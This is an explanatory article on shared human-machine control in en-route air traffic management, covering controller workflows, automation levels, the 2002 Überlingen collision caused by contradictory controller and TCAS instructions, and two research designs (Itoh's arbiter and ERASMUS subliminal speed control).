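# Shared human-machine control in air traffic management

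## Air traffic control as a control loop, and how a machine can enter it

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. Computers already gather and display most of the information it uses and raise alarms, but people still make nearly all the decisions. Under shared human-machine control, a human air traffic controller and an automated system both direct traffic in the same airspace. In this field, "controller" means the person, and "agent" means an automated system that chooses or carries out control actions, whether it learned its behaviour from data, follows written rules or computes an optimum. Much of the difficulty of the subject is that a controller and an agent can interfere with each other even when they pursue the same goals.

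### Sectors, clearances and separation

En-route controllers handle aircraft in the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent, while tower and approach controllers mostly put aircraft in order for a runway. En-route controllers mainly find and solve conflicts, according to *The Area Controller*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online encyclopedia of aviation safety. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, the minimum distance that the rules require between two aircraft. En route, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km; all miles here are nautical.) Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart. Controllers give cruising heights as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 360 is roughly 36,000 feet.

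A control centre divides its airspace into sectors and normally puts two controllers in charge of each. The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions to fly a given heading, route, level or speed. The planner controller works mainly by telephone, agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave, and looks ahead for problems.

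SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives an example of how the two divide the work. A flight is about to enter the sector at level 320 and wants to climb to 400. The planner sees that another aircraft at 400 will leave the sector at the same point, so she sets the exit level at 380. She also sees a third aircraft crossing at 360, so she advises the executive to clear the flight only to 340. The executive does so, notices a few minutes later that the flight is climbing fast, and suggests continuing straight to 380. They discuss it, the pilot confirms that he can maintain the climb rate, and the executive clears the climb.

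Unless local procedures specify otherwise, neither the planner nor the executive outranks the other, whereas in a cockpit the captain decides. The executive follows the planner's plan but may reopen it. Each also checks the other's work as far as time allows, although this is not a formal duty. Two people therefore already share control of one sector, and sitting side by side helps them a good deal.

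Clearances travel by voice radio or, increasingly, by data link, a system of text messages between the ground and the cockpit. Data link matters for automation because a machine can use it the same way a person does. For that reason, *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) assumes a future in which the controller and the automated agent both use only data link.

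### Observe, predict, decide, instruct, check

A feedback loop measures a result, compares it with the desired result and uses the difference to choose the next action. A controller does this with traffic, except that she has to act on the difference she expects some minutes ahead. SKYbrary describes the routine as scan, plan and execute, repeated until the controller hands over the position. Five steps are more useful for working out where a machine fits.

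The controller first observes the traffic, looking at each aircraft for a second or two and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. This helps her maintain an up-to-date understanding of the traffic and how it will develop, which controllers call "the picture" and researchers call situation awareness.

Then she predicts, mostly by comparing flights two at a time. de Rooij and colleagues charted how controllers do this at Eurocontrol's upper-airspace centre in Maastricht, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Controllers there check flight levels first, then directions, and compare speeds only if both leave doubt. Climbing and descending aircraft take more effort because they pass through other flights' levels and their ground speed varies. Tracks that meet at a shallow angle are harder to judge than tracks that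 cross at right angles. The charts are based on the literature and on watching two controllers for two hours each, and nobody had validated them experimentally when the paper was written. Tools help with this step. One extrapolates two aircraft along their present tracks and shows when they will be closest and how far apart they will be. Another, the near-term conflict alert, follows the cleared routes and puts an orange diamond in both aircraft's labels when it computes a loss of separation within six minutes.

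Part of a controller's decision is whether to act at all. When a conflict is still far off, controllers often wait, because wind or a clearance to another flight may resolve it. Under heavy workload they tend to act at once, which saves them from having to keep monitoring it. They have few ways to resolve a conflict: they can change an aircraft's level, heading, speed or rate of climb, or send it directly to a point further along its route. Most conflicts are familiar, and experienced controllers recall a standard solution, while busy controllers use the first acceptable one.

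The controller then gives the pilot the clearance by radio or data link and enters it in the computer. Finally, she checks that the pilot has followed it, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may comply wrongly. A heading change usually needs a second clearance to bring the aircraft back to its route.

A safety net called short-term conflict alert backs up the control loop. It uses radar tracks to warn of an imminent loss of separation, and at Maastricht it flashes two minutes before. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body that runs Europe's air traffic research programme, describes it as hard to tune because a system sensitive enough to catch every real conflict also produces false alerts. De Rooij and colleagues report that in most cases the controller is already dealing with the conflict when the alert goes off, or judges the alert premature.

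### Where an agent can enter

The United States National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) separated three tasks that automation can take over: acquiring information, making a decision, and carrying it out. The first includes observing, predicting and checking, and so covers the tools just described. An agent enters the loop at the decision step when it proposes a clearance, and at the instruction step when it sends one.

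A machine can enter the loop to different degrees. The Council used a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts first and then reports. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. The Council advised keeping uncertain and risky tasks at the lower levels. Passing an aircraft on to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a machine may do it. The consequences of a clearance to an aircraft are less predictable, because a pilot has to carry it out.

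European planning now aims higher than that. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes four successive human roles. The "enhanced decision-maker" chooses among options that the machine displays; the "director" evaluates and improves one proposed solution; the "supervisor" decides which aircraft the machine guides and can override it; and the "safeguarder" monitors a system that runs by itself until it reaches the limits of what its designers allowed for. The roadmap links these roles to the AI levels defined by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Under its targets, European air traffic management would still be at level 0 in 2030, then reach level 2, the director's level, by 2035 and level 4 for some phases of flight by 2045.

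### Why there is pressure to automate

Traffic is growing and controllers are scarce. Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) reports 11.1 million flights in the network manager's area in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 and back at the 2019 level. The summer of 2026 set a record, with an average of 35,959 flights a day from June to August (Fink, 2026, *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*). Shortages of air traffic control capacity and staff accounted for 49% of en-route delay that summer, and thunderstorms for 43%. In 2025, Eurocontrol estimated that areas with high delays had 10 to 20% fewer controllers than they needed, according to Travel Weekly's *Data backs predicted rise in summer flight delays*.

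Hiring more controllers would help where positions are vacant, but it eventually stops working as a general response to traffic growth. The classic way to absorb more traffic is to add controllers and give each pair a smaller sector, but smaller sectors require more coordination with neighbours and leave less room to turn an aircraft out of another's way. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) had already ruled out this approach as an answer to rising demand.

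None of this shows that machines must start issuing clearances. In the same record summer of 2026, delays from flow restrictions fell by 17%, to 3.3 minutes a flight. Euronews (2026) reported that Eurocontrol's list of what growing traffic requires included more controllers and better design of airspace and routes as well as faster technological innovation. New technology can also reduce capacity while it is being introduced. Eurocontrol's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026) attributed part of that June's delays in France to the changeover to a new traffic management system.

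### The ironies of automation

The standard objection to having an agent make a centre's routine decisions while the controller monitors it comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on process plants and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* describes how engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, plus the duty to watch the machine and step in when it failed.

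People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. People are even worse at taking over. Manual and mental skills decay without use, and an operator is likely to take over when something has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual. She also lacks the predictions and decisions that an operator in active control has already worked out, and these take time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process.

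A controller at Maastricht takes over a sector after a briefing of no more than a minute or two from a colleague who already understands the traffic and knows which flights need attention. But a controller who has to take back traffic after a short-term conflict alert has two minutes to understand the situation and resolve the conflict.

A further irony is that if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they come. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the operator must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even where other methods would be technically better. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid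 because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

How much of this applies to air traffic control is partly an empirical question. The National Research Council warned in 1997 that most of the evidence came from cockpits, but some has since come from control rooms. de Rooij and colleagues cite experiments in which controllers paid less attention to flights they were not controlling themselves. They also cite work in which a machine only detected conflicts and the controller still solved them; situation awareness fell and the solutions became less efficient. Automating one step in the loop can make the controller worse at the next, since the controller learned the traffic by looking for conflicts.

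### Two aircraft at flight level 360

The alternative to pure supervision is for the controller and the agent to share the work, either in series or in parallel. In a serial arrangement, they work on the same decision in turn. Typically the agent proposes a solution, called an advisory, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. In a parallel arrangement, each controls its own part of the traffic at the same time. The controller delegates certain flights to the agent and can take them back. De Rooij and colleagues favour the parallel form, arguing that controllers who still handle traffic themselves keep their skills and stay involved.

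The controller and the machine need compatible strategies as well as the same goal. A goal is the desired result, such as separation, and a strategy is a way to reach it, such as turning one aircraft behind the other. A goal can usually be reached by several strategies, and two good ones can cancel each other out.

Two aircraft, A and B, are flying level at flight level 360 and 480 knots, on tracks that cross at right angles. A is 80 miles from the crossing point and B is 84. Each covers 8 miles a minute. They are closest after ten and a quarter minutes, when A is 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it. The distance between them is then 2.8 miles, which is B's lag of 4 miles divided by the square root of 2. They will drop below the 5-mile separation minimum after about 9.9 minutes and stay below it for about 44 seconds.

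This conflict is easy to solve. Either aircraft could climb 1,000 feet to level 370, or B could turn slightly to pass further behind A. B would then have to reach the crossing point about 7.1 miles after A, which at this speed is 23 seconds later than planned, plus whatever margin the controller likes to keep. However, aircraft at cruising level often cannot climb. And where odd levels are for one half of the compass and even levels for the other, 370 is used by traffic going the opposite way, so whoever picks it must check for that traffic first.

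Now suppose the controller handles A and the agent handles B. This is a mixed conflict, a conflict between a controller's flight and an agent's flight. We consider only the climbs here, not the turn.

| | Agent leaves B at 360 | Agent climbs B to 370 |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller leaves A at 360** | Conflict remains at 360 | Solved |
| **Controller climbs A to 370** | Solved | Conflict returns at 370 |

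Each climb works only if the other aircraft stays at its level. If the controller and the agent each order a climb without telling the other, A and B meet again at level 370, as close as before and with less time left. If each waits for the other to act, the conflict remains unsolved. The short-term conflict alert would go off at about 7.9 minutes, but if it prompts both climbs at once, the same conflict occurs 1,000 feet higher. No clearance here is wrong on its own, and more skill on either side would not help.

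Any way of sharing the work therefore has to settle three questions, and the first is who acts when. A rule might give the agent the first ten minutes of a conflict and the controller the rest, or give every mixed conflict to the controller. Even in a serial arrangement, where only one solution is proposed, the outcome depends on whether the agent needs the controller's consent. If it does and she is busy, the advisory goes unanswered and both aircraft stay at 360. If the agent goes ahead unless she objects in time, B climbs, and if she has just cleared A to climb without noticing the advisory, the two aircraft conflict at 370 instead.

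In the concept of de Rooij and colleagues, the controller has the last word when she and the agent disagree. She remains responsible for every flight in the sector, including delegated ones, and can take back any of them at any moment. This authority helps with A and B only if she finds out about the agent's clearance before the aircraft have acted on both clearances.

At Maastricht, when the planner sends a clearance by data link, the changed item in the aircraft's label briefly lights up in magenta on the executive's screen. An agent's clearances could appear in the same way. The agent, however, can see the controller's clearances only once they are in the system. If the controller clears A to climb by radio and has not yet typed it in, the agent's data still show A cleared to 360, and based on those data, climbing B is the correct solution.

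A controller's intentions are harder to see than her actions. She may have noticed the conflict at once and decided to climb aircraft A in three minutes, after another flight has passed. Until she gives the instruction, the system has no record of the plan, and her waiting looks the same as not having noticed the conflict.

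## The Überlingen collision of 2002, when a controller and an automated system gave opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had been flying at flight level 360 on tracks that crossed at about a right angle. In the last minute, a controller in Zurich instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend, while a collision avoidance system in their cockpit instructed them to climb. The Boeing's crew received only their own system's instruction, which was to descend, and both crews descended.

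The main source is BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

### How TCAS chooses a climb or a descent

The automated system was TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, a type of equipment that international rules call ACAS. TCAS follows written rules and needs no ground equipment. It sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It determines the distance from the delay in the reply and the bearing with a directional antenna. Every second, the computer uses a series of replies to calculate how long until the two aircraft are closest.

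TCAS issues warnings based on the time left until the aircraft are closest. Above flight level 200, a traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before that point. The crew should then look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre on this warning alone. A resolution advisory, or RA, comes about 35 seconds before closest approach. It goes to the pilots, and the controller cannot accept or reject it, so it is not an advisory in the sense used so far. An RA is always vertical. TCAS assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

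If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The logic avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude, so it tells the lower one to descend. At Überlingen the Boeing was lower by about 50 feet, so its crew was told to descend.

### The last minute

| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
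| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to level 350 | Pilot in command orders a descent before the message ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the message | RA: climb. The nose is already going down | RA: descend |
| 21:34:58 | | | Pilot has switched off the autopilot and is starting down |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Pilot in command acknowledges | |
| 21:35:10 | | | RA: increase descent |
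| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | RA: increase climb | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft on their TCAS display and had been discussing it for well over a minute. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command and handled the radio. The captain he was supervising flew the aircraft, and the regular copilot sat behind them with no assigned duty. Three seconds after the RA, the copilot said that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the controller's second message ended the discussion.

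In that message, the controller also wrongly told the crew that the traffic was at their two o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock, to the left. He gave its level as 360, as his screen suggested. A crew that believed this would have expected to pass below the Boeing by descending. However, the flight navigator said at about this time that the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

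In the Boeing, the copilot had left his seat for the lavatory twelve seconds before the traffic advisory, so the commander was alone at the controls when the RA came. The BFU judged that he followed it correctly. The crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA, as soon as the frequency was free.

By then the controller thought he had solved the problem. He had seen on the Tupolev's label that it was descending, and he turned to another screen to deal with an Airbus crew calling on a different frequency. Their call overlapped the Boeing crew's report. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at flight level 359, within the normal tolerance for level flight. It first showed the Boeing's descent clearly at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

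TCAS can also reverse an RA, but only after the aircraft have swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet. These two descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so they never met this condition. Eurocontrol specialists simulated the encounter and found that a TCAS modification that existed before the accident would have produced a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

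### Why the controller was late

The controller needed to give his first instruction by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated. He gave it a minute later, and much of the BFU report explains the delay.

Two controllers were on duty that night. One went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other did the planner's and the executive's work for all of Zurich's airspace, along with part of the supervisor's. Then a delayed Airbus A320 that neither controller had expected approached Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. Guiding it required a second workstation, with its own frequency and a radar picture at a different scale. The remaining controller had to move between the two desks to talk to the different aircraft.

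Technicians were changing the sector layout in the computers at the same time. They had put the radar into a fallback mode, which no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans automatically and did not show the visual short-term conflict alert. Nobody had told the controller that he had lost this alert. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The BFU concludes that he would then have had ample time to act and that TCAS would never have activated. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

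The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system was faulty. The controller spent time trying to reach Friedrichshafen by phone. Meanwhile, the conflict alert at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre went off at 21:33:24, and controllers there tried eleven times to call Zurich. They did not warn the aircraft directly on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller in charge. Two extra staff in the Zurich control room, a system manager and a technical expert, might have helped, but nobody had explained their tasks to the controller.

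The Tupolev's crew had taken classroom instruction on TCAS, but their airline had no simulator fitted with it, and neither pilot at the controls had ever had to follow a real resolution advisory.

The BFU names two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the RA. It also names underlying causes. TCAS was poorly integrated into aviation, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide, failed to keep its workstations staffed at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

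The contradiction between the controller and TCAS was only one cause of the Überlingen collision. It came after a series of other defences had failed, but it still decided the outcome. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Eurocontrol simulations showed that the RAs would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them.

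### Who acted, who decided and who could see

Nothing in the design kept the controller and TCAS from acting at the same moment. TCAS is supposed to be a last line of defence if the controller fails to keep aircraft separated, but it triggers based on time, while the controller's minimum separation is a distance. The two aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots, so 35 seconds corresponded to 6.9 miles. The actual resolution advisory (RA) came at 7.1 miles, outside the usual 5-mile minimum and just outside the 7-mile minimum that applied in fallback mode that night. At such closing speeds, pilots can hear an RA while the aircraft are still farther apart than the controller's normal minimum.

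The documents disagreed about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an RA, but in an annex that dealt mainly with technical specifications. Its operating procedures left the pilot in command to use his "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could imply that the controller had priority. A European leaflet said that pilots should follow the RA if the two conflicted, but it was not legally binding on either airline. The Tupolev's own manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision, which was consistent with the instructor's decision to follow the controller, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an RA, which his decision violated.

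The third problem was that TCAS had no information about the controller's clearances, and the controller had none about the RAs. TCAS equipment could transmit an RA to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated this function, so the controller could learn of an RA only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Tupolev's crew knew about both instructions for 36 seconds but never told the controller about their RA. The Boeing's commander could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, but his own RA came during the last second of that message, and the BFU thinks he probably never took in what the message meant.

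The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed at flight level 360, and the TCAS plan would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed, but nobody could check either assumption.

### The rule that TCAS comes first

Pilots must now follow an RA even when it contradicts the controller. HindSight (2008), Eurocontrol's safety magazine, stated that they must follow every RA immediately. The BFU also wanted this rule. It accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot in this situation has no better basis for deciding than TCAS.

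Giving TCAS priority over the controller works better than the reverse because TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. An RA to climb or descend nearly always takes an aircraft away from the level the controller has cleared. If clearances always came first, crews would have to ignore most RAs, and TCAS would be of little use. If only a fresh instruction from the controller took priority, the Überlingen conflict would happen again, with the Tupolev obeying the controller and the Boeing, having heard nothing new from him, obeying TCAS.

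The rule has a drawback because TCAS has less information about the traffic than a controller. It cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, and it has no access to the controller's plans. It also cannot force pilots to comply. The TCAS in the Boeing had coordinated a climb for the Tupolev, but the climb depended on the Tupolev's pilots.

Before the accident, ICAO procedures already stated that once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an RA, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew reports that it is back on its clearance, or reports that it is returning to it and acknowledges a new one. The procedures also barred controllers from trying to change the aircraft's path once the pilot had reported the RA.

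These two provisions start at different times. On a literal reading, the Zurich controller stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft when the Boeing began its descent, a few seconds before he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. His duty not to interfere with the Boeing began only with a radio call more than 20 seconds later, which he did not hear. The first provision did little to stop him from acting, because he had not been told that his responsibility was suspended.

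### Should controllers see the instruction?

The obvious remedy is RA downlink, which sends the RA to the controller's screen. After the accident, Eurocontrol started a programme to study it as a way to keep controllers from unknowingly contradicting TCAS, as Kaminski-Morrow reported for FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes an experiment from November 2003 in which 30 controllers from ten European centres worked with RAs on their displays. Most of them saw clear operational benefits, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in contradictory instructions would be.

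SESAR JU's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014) reports that real-time simulations at Langen, Germany, confirmed that displaying resolution advisories (RAs) to controllers was feasible, but did not establish how controllers should use the display or how much it would add to safety. The simulators could not reproduce authentic RAs, so the team collected no quantitative results. Licu (2015), in *Why display TCAS resolution advisories at controller working positions*, also accepted that the technology worked but noted that none of the studies had demonstrated convincing benefits.

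One objection is that an RA may already be out of date when it reaches the controller's screen, and TCAS may by then have reversed it. SKYbrary's entry *RA Downlink* adds that a controller could, in unlikely cases, see an RA that the pilots do not have. It answers the timing objection by pointing out that everything on a radar screen is somewhat old. Late altitudes are also a problem, but controllers work with them all the time.

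Überlingen offers a rough test. The radar picture updated at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, so the previous update must have been at about 21:35:00. If the RAs had arrived with the radar picture, the controller could have seen them at 21:35:00 at the earliest, three seconds before he began to repeat his instruction. If they had missed that update, he would have seen them at 21:35:12, nine seconds after he began to repeat it.

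Even in the better case, the controller might not have known what to do. If he had said nothing, his first instruction would have remained in force, and the Tupolev was already descending on it. To help, he would have had to withdraw the instruction or tell the crew to follow TCAS, and a rule that only requires controllers to stop intervening does not cover this. A display would therefore need an accompanying procedure, and what that procedure should be is one of the questions the Langen simulations did not settle.

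### From TCAS II to ACAS X

Pilots must still follow the RA over the controller's instructions. Despite the debate about displaying RAs to controllers, no general international rule required control centres to do so as of 2025. Most airliners still used TCAS II. Its version 7.1, which European rules have required on existing airliners since December 2015, has improved reversal logic for cases where both aircraft move in the same direction.

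ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces hand-written rules for choosing RAs with a table computed in advance by optimisation. The optimisation uses a model of how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots are likely to respond, and weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the specification for the airliner version in 2018. Pilots using that version still receive vertical instructions that they have to carry out themselves, and a better choice of RA does not by itself mean that the controller knows which one they have received.

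## Two designs in which human and machine act on the same aircraft at once

The TCAS priority rule determines whose instruction counts once the controller and the machine contradict each other. Two research projects of the 2000s tried to manage simultaneous action before it led to a contradiction. The Japanese "Human As a Control Module" architecture mixes the human's command with the machine's in proportions that change from moment to moment. The European project ERASMUS had a machine change aircraft speeds so early and so slightly that the controller would not notice. Neither machine learned its behaviour from data.

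### How the arbiter mixes two commands

Itoh's *A New Architecture to Harmonize Automation with Pilot Maneuver* develops the Japanese design for the cockpit, where pilots sometimes must take over from an autopilot during an upset. The pilot, as the human module, and the autopilot, as the automatic module, send commands at the same time. A third module, the arbiter, turns them into one command for the aircraft.

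The arbiter contains a model of the aircraft. It simulates what would happen if only the pilot's command took effect, and separately what would happen with only the autopilot's. It compares each result with a target, such as a desired pitch angle, and gives more weight to the command with the smaller error. Then it adds the weighted commands:

$$u(t) = \lambda_1(t)\,x_1(t) + \lambda_2(t)\,x_2(t)$$

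Here *u* is the command that reaches the aircraft at time *t*, *x*₁ is the pilot's command and *x*₂ the autopilot's. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ always add up to 1, and they follow this rule:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{-E_{ij}(t)/\sigma}}{\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{-E_{kj}(t)/\sigma}}$$

The index *i* denotes the module whose weight we want, 1 for the pilot and 2 for the autopilot, and *k* runs over both. The index *j* runs over the *l* quantities that the arbiter monitors, such as pitch angle and vertical acceleration. The error index *E*ᵢⱼ grows with the gap between the target and what module *i* would have produced over a set number of recent time steps. The constant σ sets how strongly a difference in error affects the weights.

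For a single quantity and σ = 0.14, the value in Itoh's first test, a pilot with an error index of 0.30 gets a weight of 0.27, and an autopilot with an index of 0.16 gets 0.73. If the pilot then commands 10 degrees of elevator and the autopilot commands 2, the aircraft gets about 4.2 degrees. When σ is small, control quickly shifts almost entirely to one side as the gap between the error indices grows. At σ = 0.14, a pilot whose error index is 0.7 above the autopilot's keeps less than 1% of the control.

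Itoh tested the design on pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's large, quick corrections cause the aircraft to swing in ways he doesn't intend. She ran the test first with a mathematical model of a pilot and then with a person using a joystick in a flight simulator. Both times the arbiter shifted weight to the autopilot and the swings became smaller.

She also reconstructed an incident from 2002, when a Boeing 747-400 ran into turbulence at about 40,000 feet over Japan. In the reconstruction, the pilot takes over from the autopilot after 26 seconds and the oscillation begins. Vertical acceleration changes by up to about 4 G without the arbiter and 1.5 G with it. (A version of the simulation published two years later gave 3.4 and 1.1 G.) The reconstruction rests partly on an assumption, because the accident report did not establish when the autopilot disconnected or whether the pilot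 had disconnected it.

Itoh turned to air traffic control while at Eurocontrol's experimental centre near Paris from October 2006 to March 2007. Her *2006 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* records that she studied how the design might apply to future control systems. The arrangement now had two people in series, the controller and the pilot, with a ground system acting alongside them. In one numerical simulation, the controller ordered a Boeing 747 to descend by 1,000 to 4,000 feet at constant speed. The ground system, which had not received that order, told the same aircraft to slow by 5 feet per second, or 3 knots. The change in vertical acceleration was about 50% greater with both orders than with one alone. The arbiter reduced this change by mixing the two orders and giving the controller's less weight at the start of the manoeuvre.

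This result concerns how smoothly one aircraft flies. The arbiter simulated only that aircraft, not the traffic around it. The two orders were also already compatible, since an aircraft can descend and slow down a little at the same time.

### When the average of two good answers is a bad one

Suppose a thunderstorm lies straight ahead. The pilot steers 20 degrees to the left and the autopilot 20 degrees to the right. Both simulated paths miss the storm, so an arbiter that scores commands by whether they avoid it finds no error in either and gives each a weight of one half. The two turns then cancel, and the aircraft flies straight into the storm. The arbiter cannot detect this because it simulates each command separately and never simulates the combined command.

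The problem did not arise in Itoh's tests because they dealt with pitch. If 3 and 7 degrees nose-up are both safe, 5 degrees is normally safe too. Her rule also measures error against a single target, so the pilot and the autopilot are trying to reach the same point. But a conflict between aircraft has several acceptable solutions, with unacceptable ones between them.

Clearances make the difficulty worse because they come in steps. In the earlier example, the controller might tell aircraft B to climb to level 370 while the agent tells it to stay at 360 because the agent plans to turn aircraft A. An even mixture of the two instructions would put B at level 365, only 500 feet above A, which is half the vertical minimum.

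In the test with the 2002 incident, Itoh had the arbiter step in only when the pilot's command would take the aircraft outside fixed limits, such as 11 degrees of pitch up or down. Under a rule like that, the aircraft would follow the pilot's left turn around the storm. But the rule resolves the disagreement by giving the pilot priority, and blending starts only when the pilot's command would exceed the limits.

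As far as the published work shows, the design did not develop further into a tool for controllers. Itoh and her co-workers still called it immature in 2008, partly because its performance is limited by the quality of its aircraft model. In *Evaluation on novel architecture for harmonizing manual and automatic flight controls*, Itoh and Suzuki (2013) returned to pilots and autopilots and examined, again in simulation, how well the arbiter copes with errors in the estimated wind.

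### ERASMUS and the speed changes that controllers do not see

The ground system in Itoh's simulation was modelled on ERASMUS, a project that Eurocontrol led from 2006 to March 2009, with half the funding from the European Commission. ERASMUS started from the premise that controllers cannot predict traffic precisely and so leave wide margins. The 2010 paper *A simulation based study of subliminal control for air traffic management* describes the idea as turning this uncertainty into an advantage. If the machine's speed changes are smaller than the controller's own uncertainty, she should not notice them. The project called this "subliminal" control.

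Small changes are enough if they come early. At 560 knots, a 5% change in speed puts an aircraft 7 miles from where it would otherwise have been after 15 minutes, according to the *ERASMUS Final Report* (2009).

Each equipped aircraft sends its predicted route, with times, to the ground by data link. A computer called the solver looks for conflicts 15 to 20 minutes ahead and searches for a combination of speed changes that removes as many of them as possible. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that generates many candidate solutions and keeps recombining the best. The solver then sends the pilot a time to pass a certain waypoint. If the pilot accepts, the aircraft's flight management computer adjusts the speed to arrive on time. The solver starts over every three minutes and replaces its earlier solutions.

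The project chose an arrival time over a speed because of errors in the wind forecast. An aircraft holds its speed relative to the air, so these errors put it further off its predicted position the longer it flies. With an arrival time, the flight computer corrects for them, and the prediction is most accurate near the waypoint.

The solver could slow an aircraft by up to 6% or speed it up by up to 3%. Honeywell, the project partner that worked on the aircraft side, had found this range to be the best. These limits were well within 10%, the range in which the trials suggested that controllers did not significantly notice speed changes.

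For aircraft A and B, the arithmetic is simple. A is 80 miles from the crossing point and B is 84. If they fly at constant speeds *v*A and *v*B from now on, their closest approach in miles is

$$d = \frac{|80\,v_B - 84\,v_A|}{\sqrt{v_A^2 + v_B^2}}$$

| | Speed of A | Speed of B | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 480 knots | 480 knots | 2.8 miles |
| Solver slows B | 480 knots | 462 knots | 5.04 miles |
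| Controller also slows A | 462 knots | 462 knots | 2.8 miles |
| Solver then slows B by the full 6% | 462 knots | 451 knots | 4.2 miles |

Slowing B by 18 knots, or 3.75%, solves the conflict. But the controller may have another reason to slow A, perhaps because it is catching up with a third aircraft on the same route. She does not know that B's reduced speed is keeping the two apart. If she also slows A to 462 knots at about the same time, both fly at equal speeds again and B is 4 miles behind, the same separation as if nobody had acted.

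When the solver next recalculates, it can slow B further, but the last row of the table shows that even the largest permitted reduction would not be enough. The 4.2-mile figure also assumes that B had flown at 451 knots from the start. The solver would also have to speed A up again, against the controller's clearance. Otherwise the conflict goes back to the controller, who now has less time to solve it.

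A real solver would leave a larger margin than 0.04 miles. ERASMUS added an allowance for prediction error to the 5-mile minimum, and in some simulations required 8 miles in total. For A and B, this would use nearly the whole speed band, since slowing B by 6% and speeding up A by 3% gives 8.1 miles. A larger margin makes a small intervention by the controller less dangerous, but it uses up the speed changes the solver would need to respond.

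### What the trials found

Controllers from the centre at Aix-en-Provence took part in four rounds of simulation between November 2006 and March 2008, handling realistic traffic with the solver on or off. With the solver on, they gave fewer clearances in all conditions, and they rated the traffic as easier and safer to handle. When traffic was 20% above normal, their scores on a standard workload questionnaire were also lower with the solver on.

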